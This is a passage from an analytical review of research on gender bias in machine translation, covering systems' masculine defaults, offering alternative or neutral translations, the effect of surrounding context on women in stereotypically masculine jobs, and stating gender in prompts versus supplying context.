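| Target language | Offered choices that were needed | Needed choices that were offered | BLEU gap, ordinary model | BLEU gap, new model |
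|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 11.6 | 3.2 |

The model linked 91% to 95% of the pairs to the right person. Overall translation quality stayed the same in German and Spanish and fell by 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU points in the other languages.

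Its weakest result is that, where both the system and the reference translation offered a choice, only 38% to 62% of the system's pairs matched the reference. Synonyms probably account for much of the mismatch, because when the researchers' data program started from the reference wording, 79% to 88% of its pairs matched.

### What systems do instead

Most systems pick a gender, usually the masculine. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues measured this in *Assumed Identities* (2025) using GAMBIT, a set of 9,805 short English texts covering all 436 groups in an international classification of occupations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the texts, and experts in gender studies and social policy removed any that revealed the person's gender. Six systems then translated the rest into French and Greek.

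The researchers' score, GRAPE, compares how often a system uses a gender with how often it would under some reference:

GRAPE = (observed share − reference share) ÷ reference share

Measured against an even split, a masculine score of 0.92 means 96% of the gendered translations were masculine. The masculine share ranged from 79% for a version of NLLB to 98.5% for Google Translate, both into Greek. For Claude 3.5, it was 93.5% in French and 96% in Greek. These shares exclude translations that kept the gender open, which averaged less than 15% of the total.

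On average, the systems also used the same gender in every text for 293 of the 436 occupational groups, although each group had about 22 texts in formats ranging from news reports to conversations. Changing the surrounding text without adding a gender cue therefore made little difference. The systems' choices could also differ sharply from the labour market. Most systems used the masculine for administrative secretaries in over 80% of the French translations, but over 90% of the people in that occupation in France were women in 2023.

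A system could get a perfect GRAPE score by choosing each person's gender at random, and it would still give many users the wrong version. A system whose guesses matched labour statistics would have the same problem with male secretaries. Rebalancing a system's guesses can make its output fairer overall, but it doesn't give individual users a way to get the right translation.

Translations of naturally occurring text into Italian show a similar imbalance. In *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a linguist marked the gender of every person in a set of English sentences and in their Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART. When the English was ambiguous and the Italian showed a gender, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, while mBART used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times.

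Italian often drops the pronoun, and many adjectives have one form for both genders, so much of the ambiguous English could be translated without choosing a gender. Where a choice was necessary, it wasn't always consistent. In "you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct used a feminine form for the person in the first half (*asciutta*) and a masculine one in the second (*il bravo*). A system that linked both words to "you" would avoid this.

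### Neutral wording as a fallback

Neutral wording spares the user from choosing between translations. It also includes people who are neither men nor women, whereas the Apple system offers only masculine and feminine forms.

*Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* tests whether translation systems use gender-neutral wording when it is needed. The researchers examined how 21 systems translated adjectives from English into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic, using pairs of nearly identical sentences. For example, the stubborn person is a man in "'You're stubborn', I said to him", but could be of any gender in "'I'm stubborn', I said to him". They found five ways of avoiding a choice of gender, illustrated here in Spanish except for the second.

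| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| An adjective with one form for both genders | "fit" becomes *fuerte* |
| The neuter, in languages that have one | "cautious" becomes *varkárt* in Icelandic |
| A phrase in place of the adjective | "fit" becomes *en forma* |
| The English word left as it is | "fit" stays *fit* |
| Both endings at once | an adjective ending in *o/a* |

Even when the gender was clear, systems used neutral forms in 39% of Spanish translations and 19% of Czech and Icelandic ones, mainly because some adjectives don't change with gender. Making the gender of "I" or "you" ambiguous changed the share of neutral translations by no more than 3 percentage points in any system or language.

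Singular "they" had more effect, but only in five combinations of system and language, none of them Spanish. The largest change was in Claude 3.5's Icelandic translations, where the neutral share rose from 22% to 40%, mostly because the system added both endings. It rarely did so in Czech or Spanish. The researchers suggest that systems select the adjective first and its gender afterwards, which would explain why systems seldom use a gender-neutral synonym even when one is available.

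More text doesn't produce neutral wording either. In *Building Bridges*, Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher (2024) studied translation into German, where a counsellor can be *Berater* (masculine), *Beraterin* (feminine) or *Beratende* (neutral). German writers also join the masculine and feminine forms with an asterisk. The study had eight systems translate 115 nouns for people, first as single words. In the singular, 93% to 96% of the translations were masculine.

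They then examined how GPT-3.5 and DeepL, the two systems with the fewest masculine forms, translated the plural nouns in 433 passages. The passages from Wikipedia included two sentences before the noun's sentence and one after it. About 85% of the translations were still masculine, and neutral or inclusive forms were not significantly more common than when the words were translated in isolation. Most of the neutral forms were for nouns like "travellers", which have an ordinary neutral word in German, so the systems weren't responding to the ambiguity.

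The researchers chose passages that never reveal the gender, so the results support the argument for alternatives but are not evidence against using context that does contain a cue. The systems are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may use neutral German more readily.

### Should a fair model be uncertain?

Staliūnaitė and colleagues propose testing a model's fairness by measuring its uncertainty. A fair model should be confident when the sentence contains a gender cue and uncertain when it doesn't. Their measure is based on how much the model's translations vary, while prior bias is based on which gender the model chooses.

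The researchers have the model translate each WinoMT sentence 128 times, choosing words at random according to the model's own probabilities. Another model gives every pair of translations a similarity between 0 and 1. For each translation, *s* is its average similarity to the whole set:

uncertainty = average of −log(*s*)

If all the translations are identical, the uncertainty is 0. The researchers then compare sentences that contain "he" or "she" with versions that contain "they":

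relative entropy = (uncertainty with a cue − uncertainty without one) ÷ average of the two

A fair model should be less certain when the source gives no gender, which would give it a score below zero. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested OPUS-MT, M2M-100 and a version of OPUS-MT altered to weaken its links between occupations and gender. All the Spanish and French models scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so they were more certain when the gender was missing. The Ukrainian models scored around −0.1, and the Russian models had mixed scores. The Spanish and French models translated better overall, so higher translation quality didn't come with more appropriate uncertainty.

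One of their examples is "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair". The other versions replace "she" with "he" or "they". The table shows the uncertainty for each version, and the last row gives the result of applying the formula to these figures.

| Pronoun | OPUS-MT, Spanish | OPUS-MT, Ukrainian | Altered OPUS-MT, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.75 | 2.41 | 1.57 |
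| she | 1.64 | 2.75 | 2.05 |
| they | 0.74 | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Relative entropy | 0.47 | 0.08 | −0.11 |

When the source pronoun was "she", the model translated "mechanic" into Spanish sometimes as masculine and sometimes as feminine, even though the pronoun specifies the gender. When the pronoun was "they", which leaves the gender open, the model used only the masculine.

The Ukrainian figures show a weakness in the measure. With "they", the original model always translated the mechanic as a man and the altered model always as a woman. Neither model varied the gender, yet the altered model gets the score of a fair one. The measure responds to any variation in the translations, including in wording, so a score for a single sentence can mislead. Averages over many sentences are safer, but they could have the same problem if one version of the sentences leads to more varied wording.

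A system can't rely on its own uncertainty to decide when to prompt the user, because the Spanish and French models were more uncertain when the source made the gender clear. It needs a separate check for ambiguity, like the first step of the Apple program.

### What translation products have offered

Some products already offer alternatives. In 2025 examples from *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, Google Translate gave masculine and feminine versions of Spanish adjectives, but it tended to give only the masculine in Icelandic and never offered a neutral version. In an English-to-Greek example from Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues that identified people only by their jobs, Google Translate made the doctor, the CEO and the plumber men and the nurse, the secretary and the cleaner women, apparently without offering a choice.

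ChatGPT and Claude 3.7 used the masculine when the researchers asked only for a translation. They gave a masculine and a feminine version when told to consider the person's gender, and used neutral wording only after a reminder that gender isn't binary. Users could therefore get alternatives from a chatbot in 2025, but they had to know about the problem and ask. These are individual examples, and the products may behave differently now.

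### Gender from the speaker's voice

Speech translation has a source of information that written text lacks. "I went" gives no gender in English, but in Hindi a man says *gaya* and a woman says *gayi*. In September 2026, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore announced HGAST, a program that corrects these verb forms in translations from English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. It works on the output of existing speech translation systems, so nobody has to retrain them. Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) describes four steps:

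1. The program detects the speaker's gender from the voice.
2. It examines the structure of the sentence to find which verb form should match the speaker.
3. A language model, restricted to verified substitutions, replaces the wrong words.
4. The program checks that the meaning, grammar and structure of the sentence haven't changed.

According to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026), accuracy for female speakers was as high as 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. These are the best results, but they suggest that correcting the verb is largely solvable once the program has a gender.

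The objection to the first step is that a voice can be misleading evidence of a person's gender. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) acknowledges earlier researchers' point that voice cues can fail for some people, including transgender people and children. A transgender woman whose voice the program classifies as male would get masculine verbs throughout, and if she doesn't read Hindi, she might never find out. This error is also more personal than a masculine default because the program has classified her in particular. A voice, like a speaker tag, also gives no information about the gender of other people she mentions.

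The system in the 2025 study has an automatic mode that uses the speaker's voice, and lets the speaker override it with a masculine or feminine mode. The user chooses once instead of at every sentence, which is the better default for anyone who will use the system repeatedly. The system has no mode for non-binary speakers, although users of large language models can request inclusive forms in a prompt.

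### The costs of not choosing

Alternatives take effort from the user. The Greek example has six ambiguous people and therefore 64 possible combinations, far too many to read. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues raise this growth as an objection to the whole approach. Linking the forms to each person largely addresses this objection, since the user then makes six choices instead of comparing 64 sentences. Six choices is still a lot for one sentence, and the system will sometimes offer unnecessary choices. In the Apple tests, between 6% and 19% of the sentences for which the system offered a choice didn't need one.

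The user must also know which gender is correct. Someone translating their own CV does, and a choice of translations could spare a woman much of the extra editing that Savoldi and colleagues measured. Neutral wording suits a job advertisement better, because the future employee could be anyone.

Neutral wording can be contrived, though how badly depends on the language and the word. Replacing "muscular" with "having muscles" does little harm, but a long text full of such substitutions would read oddly. If a system uses neutral wording only where the source does, people whom the English calls "they" may also get worse translations than everyone else. Using neutral wording for everybody would avoid this disparity but discard gender that the source specified.

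A translation can use gender-neutral wording and still contain stereotypes. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* reports that systems translated "modest" as "humble" in masculine contexts and as "covered" in feminine ones. Both translations could be grammatically neutral, but choosing between them by gender treats men and women differently.

Alternatives are hardest to offer in bulk translation. A company that translates thousands of product reviews overnight has nobody to ask and must publish a single version of each. The Apple researchers faced the same problem when they tested their system on ordinary text with one reference translation per sentence. They had the program choose whichever form had the higher probability under the model, which brings back the default that the alternatives were meant to avoid.

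For bulk work, it is sensible to use neutral wording wherever the target language has an ordinary neutral word, and to record anyone whose gender is still ambiguous. The Apple system's links already identify these people, and the researchers suggest using the links to alert human translators. An editor could then check only the few texts where a wrong gender would matter, such as biographies.

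## Does context help when the person does not fit the stereotype?

A model might use gender cues from elsewhere in a document mainly when they agree with the stereotype. If the previous sentence refers to the person as "she", for example, the model might translate "nurse" with a feminine form but still translate "mechanic" with a masculine one. Advocates of context expect such cues to reduce bias, and average accuracy would still rise in this case, but women in jobs associated with men would benefit little.

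Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024), in *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, tested this by separating their results by gender and by type of job. Their models are from the generation before large language models, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the study is still the most direct test.

### Adding the previous sentence

The researchers trained a sentence-level model and a context-aware model for translation from English into each of German and French. The context-aware model also receives the previous English sentence. It starts from the sentence-level model and continues training on documents whose sentences are in their original order. The researchers trained the German models on about 5.9 million sentence pairs. They trained the French sentence-level model on 11.2 million pairs, but its context-aware version on only about 235,000 more, all from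 TED talks.

The test was the contextual part of MT-GenEval, and the main score is contrastive.

Context raised overall accuracy from 54.2% to 69.3% in German and from 53.4% to 69.2% in French. Nearly all of the improvement was for women, for whom accuracy rose from 16.4% to 47.1% in German and from 14.2% to 42.1% in French. Accuracy for men was already about 92% and changed by less than 4 points.

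The researchers then divided the people by the stereotype of their job.

| Person | German, no context | German, with context | French, no context | French, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, stereotypically feminine job | 17.33% | 56.00% | 21.33% | 49.33% |
| Woman, stereotypically masculine job | 18.00% | 40.00% | 8.72% | 30.87% |
| Man, stereotypically feminine job | 88.67% | 89.33% | 87.33% | 96.67% |
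| Man, stereotypically masculine job | 97.33% | 93.33% | 97.33% | 97.33% |

Without context, the German model did almost equally badly for women in stereotypically feminine jobs (17.33) and women in stereotypically masculine ones (18.00). Context helped both groups, but it added 38.67 points for the first, bringing it to 56.00, and only 22.00 for the second, bringing it to 40.00. Women in stereotypically masculine jobs therefore went from 0.67 points ahead to 16.00 points behind.

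In French, the first group already scored 12.61 points higher than the second without context (21.33 versus 8.72). Context added 28.00 points for the first group and 22.15 for the second, which widened the gap to 18.46 points (49.33 versus 30.87).

### How much the gap grew

Gete and Etchegoyhen conclude that context helped "mainly" in stereotypically feminine professions and increased the disparity between the two groups. The German figures support the claim about disparity well, but the French figures support it only weakly. The percentages imply that each group contained about 150 women. The French gap therefore grew by about nine women (5.85 points), which could easily be chance, while the German gap grew by about 25 (16.67 points).

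The French result also depends on how one measures the gap, which grew in percentage points with context but shrank as a ratio. Without context, the French model was 2.4 times as likely to get a woman's gender right when her job was stereotypically feminine as when it was stereotypically masculine. With context, it was 1.6 times as likely.

"Mainly" is too strong for either language. Besides the two stereotyped groups, the test includes about 250 women in neutral jobs. The averages for all women imply that accuracy for this group rose from about 15% to 46% in German and from about 13% to 44% in French. Women in neutral jobs account for roughly half of the additional correct choices, and women in stereotypically feminine jobs account for about a third in German and just over a quarter in French.

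Context also helped women in stereotypically masculine jobs a good deal. The accuracy gap between them and men in the same kind of job fell from 79 points to 53 in German, and from 89 to 66 in French. Context reduced the masculine default for every group of women, but least for those in stereotypically masculine jobs.

Context probably does not simply strengthen stereotypes, because accuracy should then have fallen for men in stereotypically feminine jobs. In French, their accuracy rose by more than 9 points, which almost closed the gap between them and men in stereotypically masculine jobs. On average across women and men, context added about 19 points for stereotypically feminine jobs in both German and French, but only 9 points in German and 11 in French for stereotypically masculine jobs. The models seem to have used the cue more readily for jobs like nursing, whether a woman or a man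 held them. Manna and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 2025 with cues inside the sentence.

### What the translations looked like

The contrastive scores are probably higher than the accuracy a user would have seen. Gete and Etchegoyhen also had the models write their own translations and measured the strict accuracy of the output. For women, context raised this score from 4.9% to 22.9% in German and from 8.9% to 29.7% in French. Even with context, 47.8% of the German translations about women and 51.2% of the French ones contained a masculine form. Gete and Etchegoyhen don't divide these results by stereotype, so the size of the stereotype gap in the models' own translations is unknown.

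In one German example where context helped, the source says that Levavasseur "is a trained nurse's aide", and the sentence before it begins "She is a divorced single mother". The sentence-level model wrote *ein ausgebildeter Pflegeassistent*, a male care assistant. The context-aware model wrote *eine ausgebildete Krankenschwester*, which corrects the gender but also changes her job to nurse, a job with a strongly feminine name in German.

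Both models used the masculine *un officier* when translating "an officer, entrusted to fly nuclear weapons, who lied" into French, although the previous sentence mentions "Flinn's case" and "her high visibility in Air Force recruitment advertisements". The stereotype may not be the only difficulty. The reader has to infer that the officer is Flinn, whereas Levavasseur is named in the sentence about her job. French has also traditionally used *officier* for women, so the training data probably contained few feminine alternatives.

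These examples point to a weakness in the comparison. Women in stereotypically feminine jobs and women in stereotypically masculine jobs appear in different Wikipedia passages, and the cues may be clearer in one set of passages than in the other. A stricter test would keep the passage the same and change only the job.

### Context without a gender cue

A user who pastes in the previous paragraph may not check whether it indicates the person's gender. Gete and Etchegoyhen therefore also tested uninformative context, this time from Basque into Spanish. Basque pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she", so a translator into Spanish often has to choose between *él* and *ella*.

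The researchers used a test set in which the preceding Spanish sentence reveals the person's gender but the preceding Basque sentence doesn't. Their context-aware model received only the Basque. They chose the sentences from parliamentary debates because earlier work had found a strong masculine tendency there. In a third condition, they kept the parliamentary sentences but replaced the context with Basque sentences from TED talks, which also contained no gender cue.

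| Context | Accuracy, masculine | Accuracy, feminine | Feminine cases translated correctly | Feminine cases translated with a wrong form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 4% | 70% |
| Previous sentence from parliament | 98% | 2% | 0% | 74% |
| Sentence from a TED talk | 88% | 12% | 4% | 70% |

The first two columns are contrastive scores, and the last two come from the model's own translations. Overall contrastive accuracy was 50% in all three conditions, as expected when the input doesn't settle the gender. This average doesn't show the effect of the parliamentary context, which strengthened the masculine default so much that the model almost never preferred the feminine.

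One test sentence means "But in this case, regretting your situation, he or she is right." Without context, the model preferred *ella tiene razón* ("she is right"). It switched to *él* ("he") when the previous sentence was about someone's government partner correcting something in a department. It kept *ella* when the context was "No one has ever told me that", from a TED talk.

The effect may come from very few sentences. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of two, which suggests about 50 test sentences for each gender. If so, the fall from 10% to 2% means a change from five sentences to one. The model's own translations changed in the same direction, but by even less. The result is a good reason to test whether uninformative context does harm, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

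### Does the context signal a male-dominated subject?

Gete and Etchegoyhen suggest that a parliamentary sentence gives the model information about the kind of text it is translating. Most people in the parliamentary training data are presumably men, so this information would make a masculine translation more likely even when the sentence does not indicate gender.

The TED experiment supports part of this explanation by showing that longer input alone doesn't push the model towards the masculine, so something about the parliamentary sentences must matter. Results from other systems also suggest that the subject of a text can influence gender in its translation. *Translate With Care* (2025), a study of translation from genderless languages, reports that GPT-4 and Google Translate used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones in contexts of leadership and professional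 success.

However, the TED sentences differed from the original context in subject and also came from unrelated documents. The model may have learned to ignore a previous sentence that has no connection with the current one, which would also explain why the results returned to roughly where they were without context.

The parliamentary context may also have introduced another person. In the example above, it mentions a government partner, and the model could take the pronoun in the next sentence to refer to that person. If it assumed that a government partner is a man, it would choose *él*. The TED sentence mentions nobody in particular. If this explanation is right, the model applies the masculine default for a noun to the pronoun it links to that noun, and the general subject of the text matters less.

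An experiment could distinguish these explanations by taking context from a different parliamentary debate. This unrelated context should still strengthen the masculine default if the effect comes from the subject, but not if it comes from the connection between consecutive sentences. Gete and Etchegoyhen didn't run this test, or the reverse test of putting parliamentary context before sentences from TED talks.

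The study used only small models that could process just one extra sentence. A language model given a whole document might find a clearer cue several sentences away, or connect the pronoun to the right person more reliably. It would also receive more uninformative text. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

### Stereotypes in short dialogues

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2024), in *WMT24 Test Suite*, tested larger models on short passages of dialogue. A typical passage is "The chaste secretary smiled. 'I think I'm …,' she said to the handsome analyst." The missing word is an adjective that must agree with the speaker's gender in Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. The cue to that gender, "she", is outside the quoted speech and comes after the adjective. The speaker's gender fits the stereotype in only half of the comparison; in the rest, for example, the chaste secretary is a man.

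| System | Spanish, fits stereotype | Spanish, opposes stereotype | Czech, fits stereotype | Czech, opposes stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.0% | 52.8% | 100% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 74.3% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 86.3% | 100% | 64.0% |
| Tower 70B | 99.5% | 97.1% | 100% | 86.7% |

All four systems had enough information to get every case right. GPT-4 still failed on almost half of the Spanish cases that opposed the stereotype, so a large model and a nearby cue were not enough in 2024. The translation model Tower did much better in Spanish. This is consistent with later tests by Manna and colleagues, in which translation training made success less dependent on whether a job was stereotypically female.

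The passages are templates, and descriptions such as "chaste" and "handsome" make the stereotype stronger than a job title alone would. The scores also combine women who don't fit the stereotype with men who don't. The results show that stereotypes can persist despite context, but not whether context widens the gap, because the researchers didn't compare the same passages with and without the cue.

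Dawkins and colleagues also found that uninformative context, such as an adverb describing how someone spoke, could change the speaker's gender in the translation. With no adverb after "I said", one system translating into Czech made the speaker masculine 30% of the time. The share rose to 62% with a stereotypically masculine adverb such as "suavely" and fell to 5% with a stereotypically feminine one such as "gently". GPT-4's Spanish translations barely responded to the adverb because they were at least 97% masculine in every case. A model can therefore be unaffected by misleading context simply because it defaults so strongly to one gender.

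The other speaker's gender also affected the translation. When a speaker's gender was unknown, Claude 3.5 used feminine Spanish adjectives 42% of the time if the other speaker was a man and 7% if the other was a woman. It tended to treat the conversation as one between a man and a woman. IKUN, a smaller system, did the reverse, using feminine adjectives 26% of the time with a man and 73% with a woman.

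### Newer models and uninformative context

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied a similar effect in English, without translation. They gave five open language models sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair" and had them choose "he" or "she". The sentence doesn't reveal the mechanic's gender, so an unbiased model should choose each equally often.

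The researchers then put another sentence in front, in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her car" or "his car" will be ready in the morning. The pronoun refers to the customer, not the mechanic, but it still shifted the models' choice of gender for the mechanic, usually towards the customer's gender. The effect was larger when the customer was a woman. In four of the five models, these sentences changed the choices more than unrelated sentences without pronouns did.

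The extra sentence also reduced the influence of stereotypes. Without it, the choices of four models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is, but when it was added, the correlation disappeared in all but one case, where it weakened. This is compatible with the widening gap in German, because Gete and Etchegoyhen measured whether models followed a correct cue. Here there was no correct answer, and the other person's pronoun outweighed the stereotype. The result is no fairer to the mechanic, whose gender in the translation now depends on the customer's.

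In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, a statistical test found a dependence on context that a uniform tendency to repeat the preceding pronoun could not explain. The effect of a given piece of uninformative context is therefore hard to predict, and correcting a model's average bias wouldn't remove it.

This makes the harm that Gete and Etchegoyhen reported more plausible in current models, but it doesn't confirm their explanation. The Basque context contained no gendered pronoun, so it more closely resembles the unrelated sentences, which had weaker effects in most of the models. The study also gives some support to the idea that gender spreads from one person to another, as happened between the customer and the mechanic.

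### The missing test of whole documents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare language models' translations with and without whole-document context and separate the results by the person's gender and the job's gender stereotype. Several studies cover part of the question.

*Glitter* (Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whole documents. It has 909 English passages, generally four sentences long, for translation into German. The gender cue may be in the same sentence as the relevant noun, or in an earlier or later one. The models tested defaulted to masculine forms and had difficulty with explicit cues in the context. But the nouns are plural, as in "musicians like her", and the passages are grouped by the people's gender, not by whether it fits a stereotype. A masculine plural in German can also refer to a mixed group, so models may default to the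 masculine more strongly here than they would for one woman.

For Basque, *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* tested current systems on 1,827 sentences without surrounding text, so it can't show whether parliamentary context would still strengthen the masculine default.

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* tested Gemma-3-27B with and without preceding context, on the same part of MT-GenEval that Gete and Etchegoyhen used, but reports the improvement only as an average over everyone. Sorting those translations by gender and type of job would take little work, and would show whether context still helps women less in stereotypically masculine jobs when a newer model translates. Testing the effect of a whole document would require longer passages.

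## Context and explicit instructions compared on the same sentences

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, by Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, compares context with a stated gender on the same sentences. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B translate MT-GenEval from English into its eight target languages. Stating the person's gender gave better results than supplying the preceding text, but with the preceding text the model had to infer the gender itself.

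### The prompts

Most of the study concerns tone and audience, but the gender test uses the same conditions. The standard prompt describes the model as an expert translator, names the target language and includes an instruction to return only the translation. The table shows what follows this prompt, with the tired doctor example in place of a sentence from MT-GenEval. The wording of the stated gender is also illustrative.

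| Input | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Sentence alone | The new doctor is tired. |
| Paragraph context | She has been on duty since midnight. [TRANSLATE] The new doctor is tired. [/TRANSLATE] |
| Stated gender | Instruction: The doctor is a woman. Text: The new doctor is tired. |
| Self-written instruction | Instruction: (a brief by the model itself) Text: The new doctor is tired. |

The self-written instruction takes two steps. The model first reads the paragraph, with a tag marking the sentence to translate, and writes a short brief for a translator. It then translates the sentence using only this brief. The prompt no longer contains "she", so if the brief doesn't indicate that the doctor is a woman, the model has to guess the doctor's gender.

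### Results in eight languages

In MT-GenEval's contextual subset, the gender cue appears only in the preceding text. When the model was given the sentence alone, its average strict accuracy was 47.0%. Under this measure, a translation counts as correct only if it contains a word of the correct gender. Accuracy was higher with each of the other three inputs.

| Target language | Paragraph context | Stated gender | Self-written instruction |
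|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 66.6% | 72.2% | 58.7% |
| French | 73.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| German | 67.3% | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Hindi | 56.8% | 65.0% | 53.3% |
| Italian | 65.6% | 72.2% | 58.4% |
| Portuguese | 73.7% | 77.0% | 66.9% |
| Russian | 60.2% | 64.8% | 53.1% |
| Spanish | 76.6% | 81.9% | 70.6% |
| Average | 67.5% | 72.9% | 60.7% |

In every language, the stated gender did better than the paragraph, by 3.3 points (Portuguese) to 8.2 points (Hindi), and the paragraph did better than the self-written instruction, by 3.5 points (Hindi) to 8.8 points (French).

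### Why the comparison is unequal

When given the paragraph, the model has to connect "she" to the doctor before it can choose feminine forms, a step it can skip when the instruction states the gender. The 5.4-point gap between the two averages therefore mainly measures how often Gemma failed to get the gender from the paragraph. It doesn't show that an instruction would still be better if the model had to find the gender first.

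Stating the person's gender raised the score by 25.9 points over the sentence alone. Providing the paragraph as context raised it by 20.5 points, about four-fifths as much, without anyone having to look up the person's gender.

Stating the gender also works better partly because it makes the gender explicit. Restating it helped even in the counterfactual subset, where the sentence already contains the cue.

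A model can also translate documents well and still miss the relevant word in them. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, tested nine large language models against two older translation models. The language models translated documents better overall but were no better with pronouns. Mohammed and Niculae recommend training models to focus on the relevant parts of the context.

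The gender test used only a paragraph prompt with one sentence tagged, which may have put context at a further disadvantage. In their experiments on tone, Merx and colleagues also tried numbering the sentences and having the model translate all of them. For Gemma-3-27B, this raised the score for how well a translation suited its purpose by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with no context, while tagging one sentence lowered it by 2.3.

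Newer models made better use of the tagged paragraph, which raised the score by 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B and 2.9 for GPT-5.4. These results concern tone, so they can't show how much gender accuracy would change, but they suggest that context can achieve more than 67.5%.

### When the model writes the instruction

The self-written instruction removes the advantage of being given the answer, and average accuracy was 7 points lower with it than with the paragraph. The instruction gave higher accuracy than context only when someone else supplied the gender.

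Gemma may still have read the paragraphs correctly. The study's standard request for a brief covers the setting, audience and tone, but not gender. If the researchers used it here, Gemma could have written a brief that met the request but left out gender, the one fact it would need. The average score is about what one would expect if just over half of the briefs conveyed the correct gender and the rest gave no indication of it.

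Checking this would require the briefs from the gender test. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn's data release, *Tailoring MT to Audience and Intent* (2026), includes only aggregate scores for that test, though it does include the self-written briefs from the tone experiments.

Self-written briefs were much more useful for tone. They gave Gemma-3-27B 71% of the benefit of a brief prepared in advance, while the tagged paragraph made the translations less suitable. A brief that describes a chat between friends contains most of the information needed to choose an informal tone, but it can easily leave out which of the friends is a woman.

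### A closer comparison from 2024

Lee and colleagues had already run a more equal comparison on the same subset of MT-GenEval, using ChatGPT 3.5. The model always received both the sentence with the cue and the sentence about the person. In one condition, the prompt also stated the person's gender. In another, the model had to write down who the person was and which pronouns they used before translating. This prompt included a few worked examples, so Lee and colleagues also tested examples without the written inference.

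The table gives accuracy for women. For men it was at least 97% in every condition.

| Input in addition to both sentences | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2% | 81.4% | 68.7% |
| Stated gender | 94.4% | 89.7% | 81.2% |
| Examples | 85.8% | 86.5% | 72.7% |
| Examples and the model's own inference | 90.4% | 88.0% | 76.3% |

These figures are higher than strict accuracy would be, because they count only the gendered words that match a reference translation.

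Stating the gender in the prompt added 4.6 points in Spanish, 1.5 in French and 3.6 in Italian, compared with giving examples alone. Lee and colleagues compare it with the prompt that has no examples. That makes the average gain about 6 points, but nearly half of it comes from the examples.

The self-written instruction in the 2026 study did worse than context, while the written inference here did better, probably for two reasons. Lee and colleagues' prompt specifically required the model to identify the gender, and the model still had the original text while it translated. The two studies also used different models and scoring, so comparing them can't show how much each reason matters.

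Stating the gender was still the most accurate method, even without examples. A program, not a person, determined that gender by picking out the noun phrase in the second sentence and looking for words such as "he" or "she" in the first. On this test, a simple word list identified the person's gender more reliably than ChatGPT did.

The test suits a word list unusually well, because each main sentence mentions only one person and Currey and colleagues used gendered words to find the preceding sentences. In a passage about a female doctor and her male patient, a word list would match both "she" and "he" without showing which refers to the doctor.

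Lee and colleagues also report results for a translation model retrained to follow pronouns. Given both sentences but not the gender, it reached 97.0% for women in Spanish, 87.5% in French and 91.4% in Italian. In Spanish and Italian, it did better than ChatGPT did with the gender stated. A model that has learned to use context may therefore gain little from a constraint.

However, the retraining lowered BLEU by between 2.4 and 6.3 points. On WinoMT, the same model also applied one person's gender to other people in the sentence, an error that a test with one person per sentence can't reveal.

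### A lexical constraint in ordinary prose

Merx and colleagues call any guidance placed above the sentence an "instruction", whether it concerns tone or gender. But a statement of someone's gender is also a lexical constraint. "The doctor is a woman" requires *doctora* rather than *doctor*, as the older tag "doctor (F)" does, whereas "use casual language" allows either.

Some instructions are context rather than constraints, and they reveal gender only for some sentences. One of the study's examples describes the text as a conversation between two female friends. That is enough to translate "I'm tired" correctly into Spanish, since the speaker must be a woman. It doesn't help with "The new doctor is tired", because the doctor may be someone the friends are talking about.

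A requested gender can override the gender in the source sentence. In *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization*, Jauregi Unanue, Sadoughi and colleagues (2026) requested a masculine and a feminine translation of each MT-GenEval sentence. One English sentence begins "He participated in many campaigns", and its feminine Spanish translation calls him *una soldado condecorada*, a decorated female soldier. Claude 3 Sonnet used the requested gender in 93.6% of the translations that the scoring could classify. If a user requests the wrong gender, the model will therefore probably use it, even when the text contradicts it.

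Because the constraint is written in prose, it works only if the model can follow instructions, and further training for translation can weaken this ability. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) tests it by telling models to reverse the gender in MT-GenEval sentences, along with tasks on formality and length. It reports that general methods to stop a model forgetting earlier abilities don't preserve its ability to follow translation instructions. Context may therefore be more dependable than a stated gender for a specialised translation model.

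Small models can fail to produce any translation when given extra instructions. When Merx and colleagues added instructions about tone and audience, the share of sentences that Gemma-3-4B failed to translate rose from 7.0% to 45.5% in Javanese and from 2.6% to 16.5% in Ukrainian. A short statement of gender is simpler than most of these instructions and might cause fewer failures, but the gender test covered only the 27-billion-parameter model.

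### What remains wrong when the gender is stated

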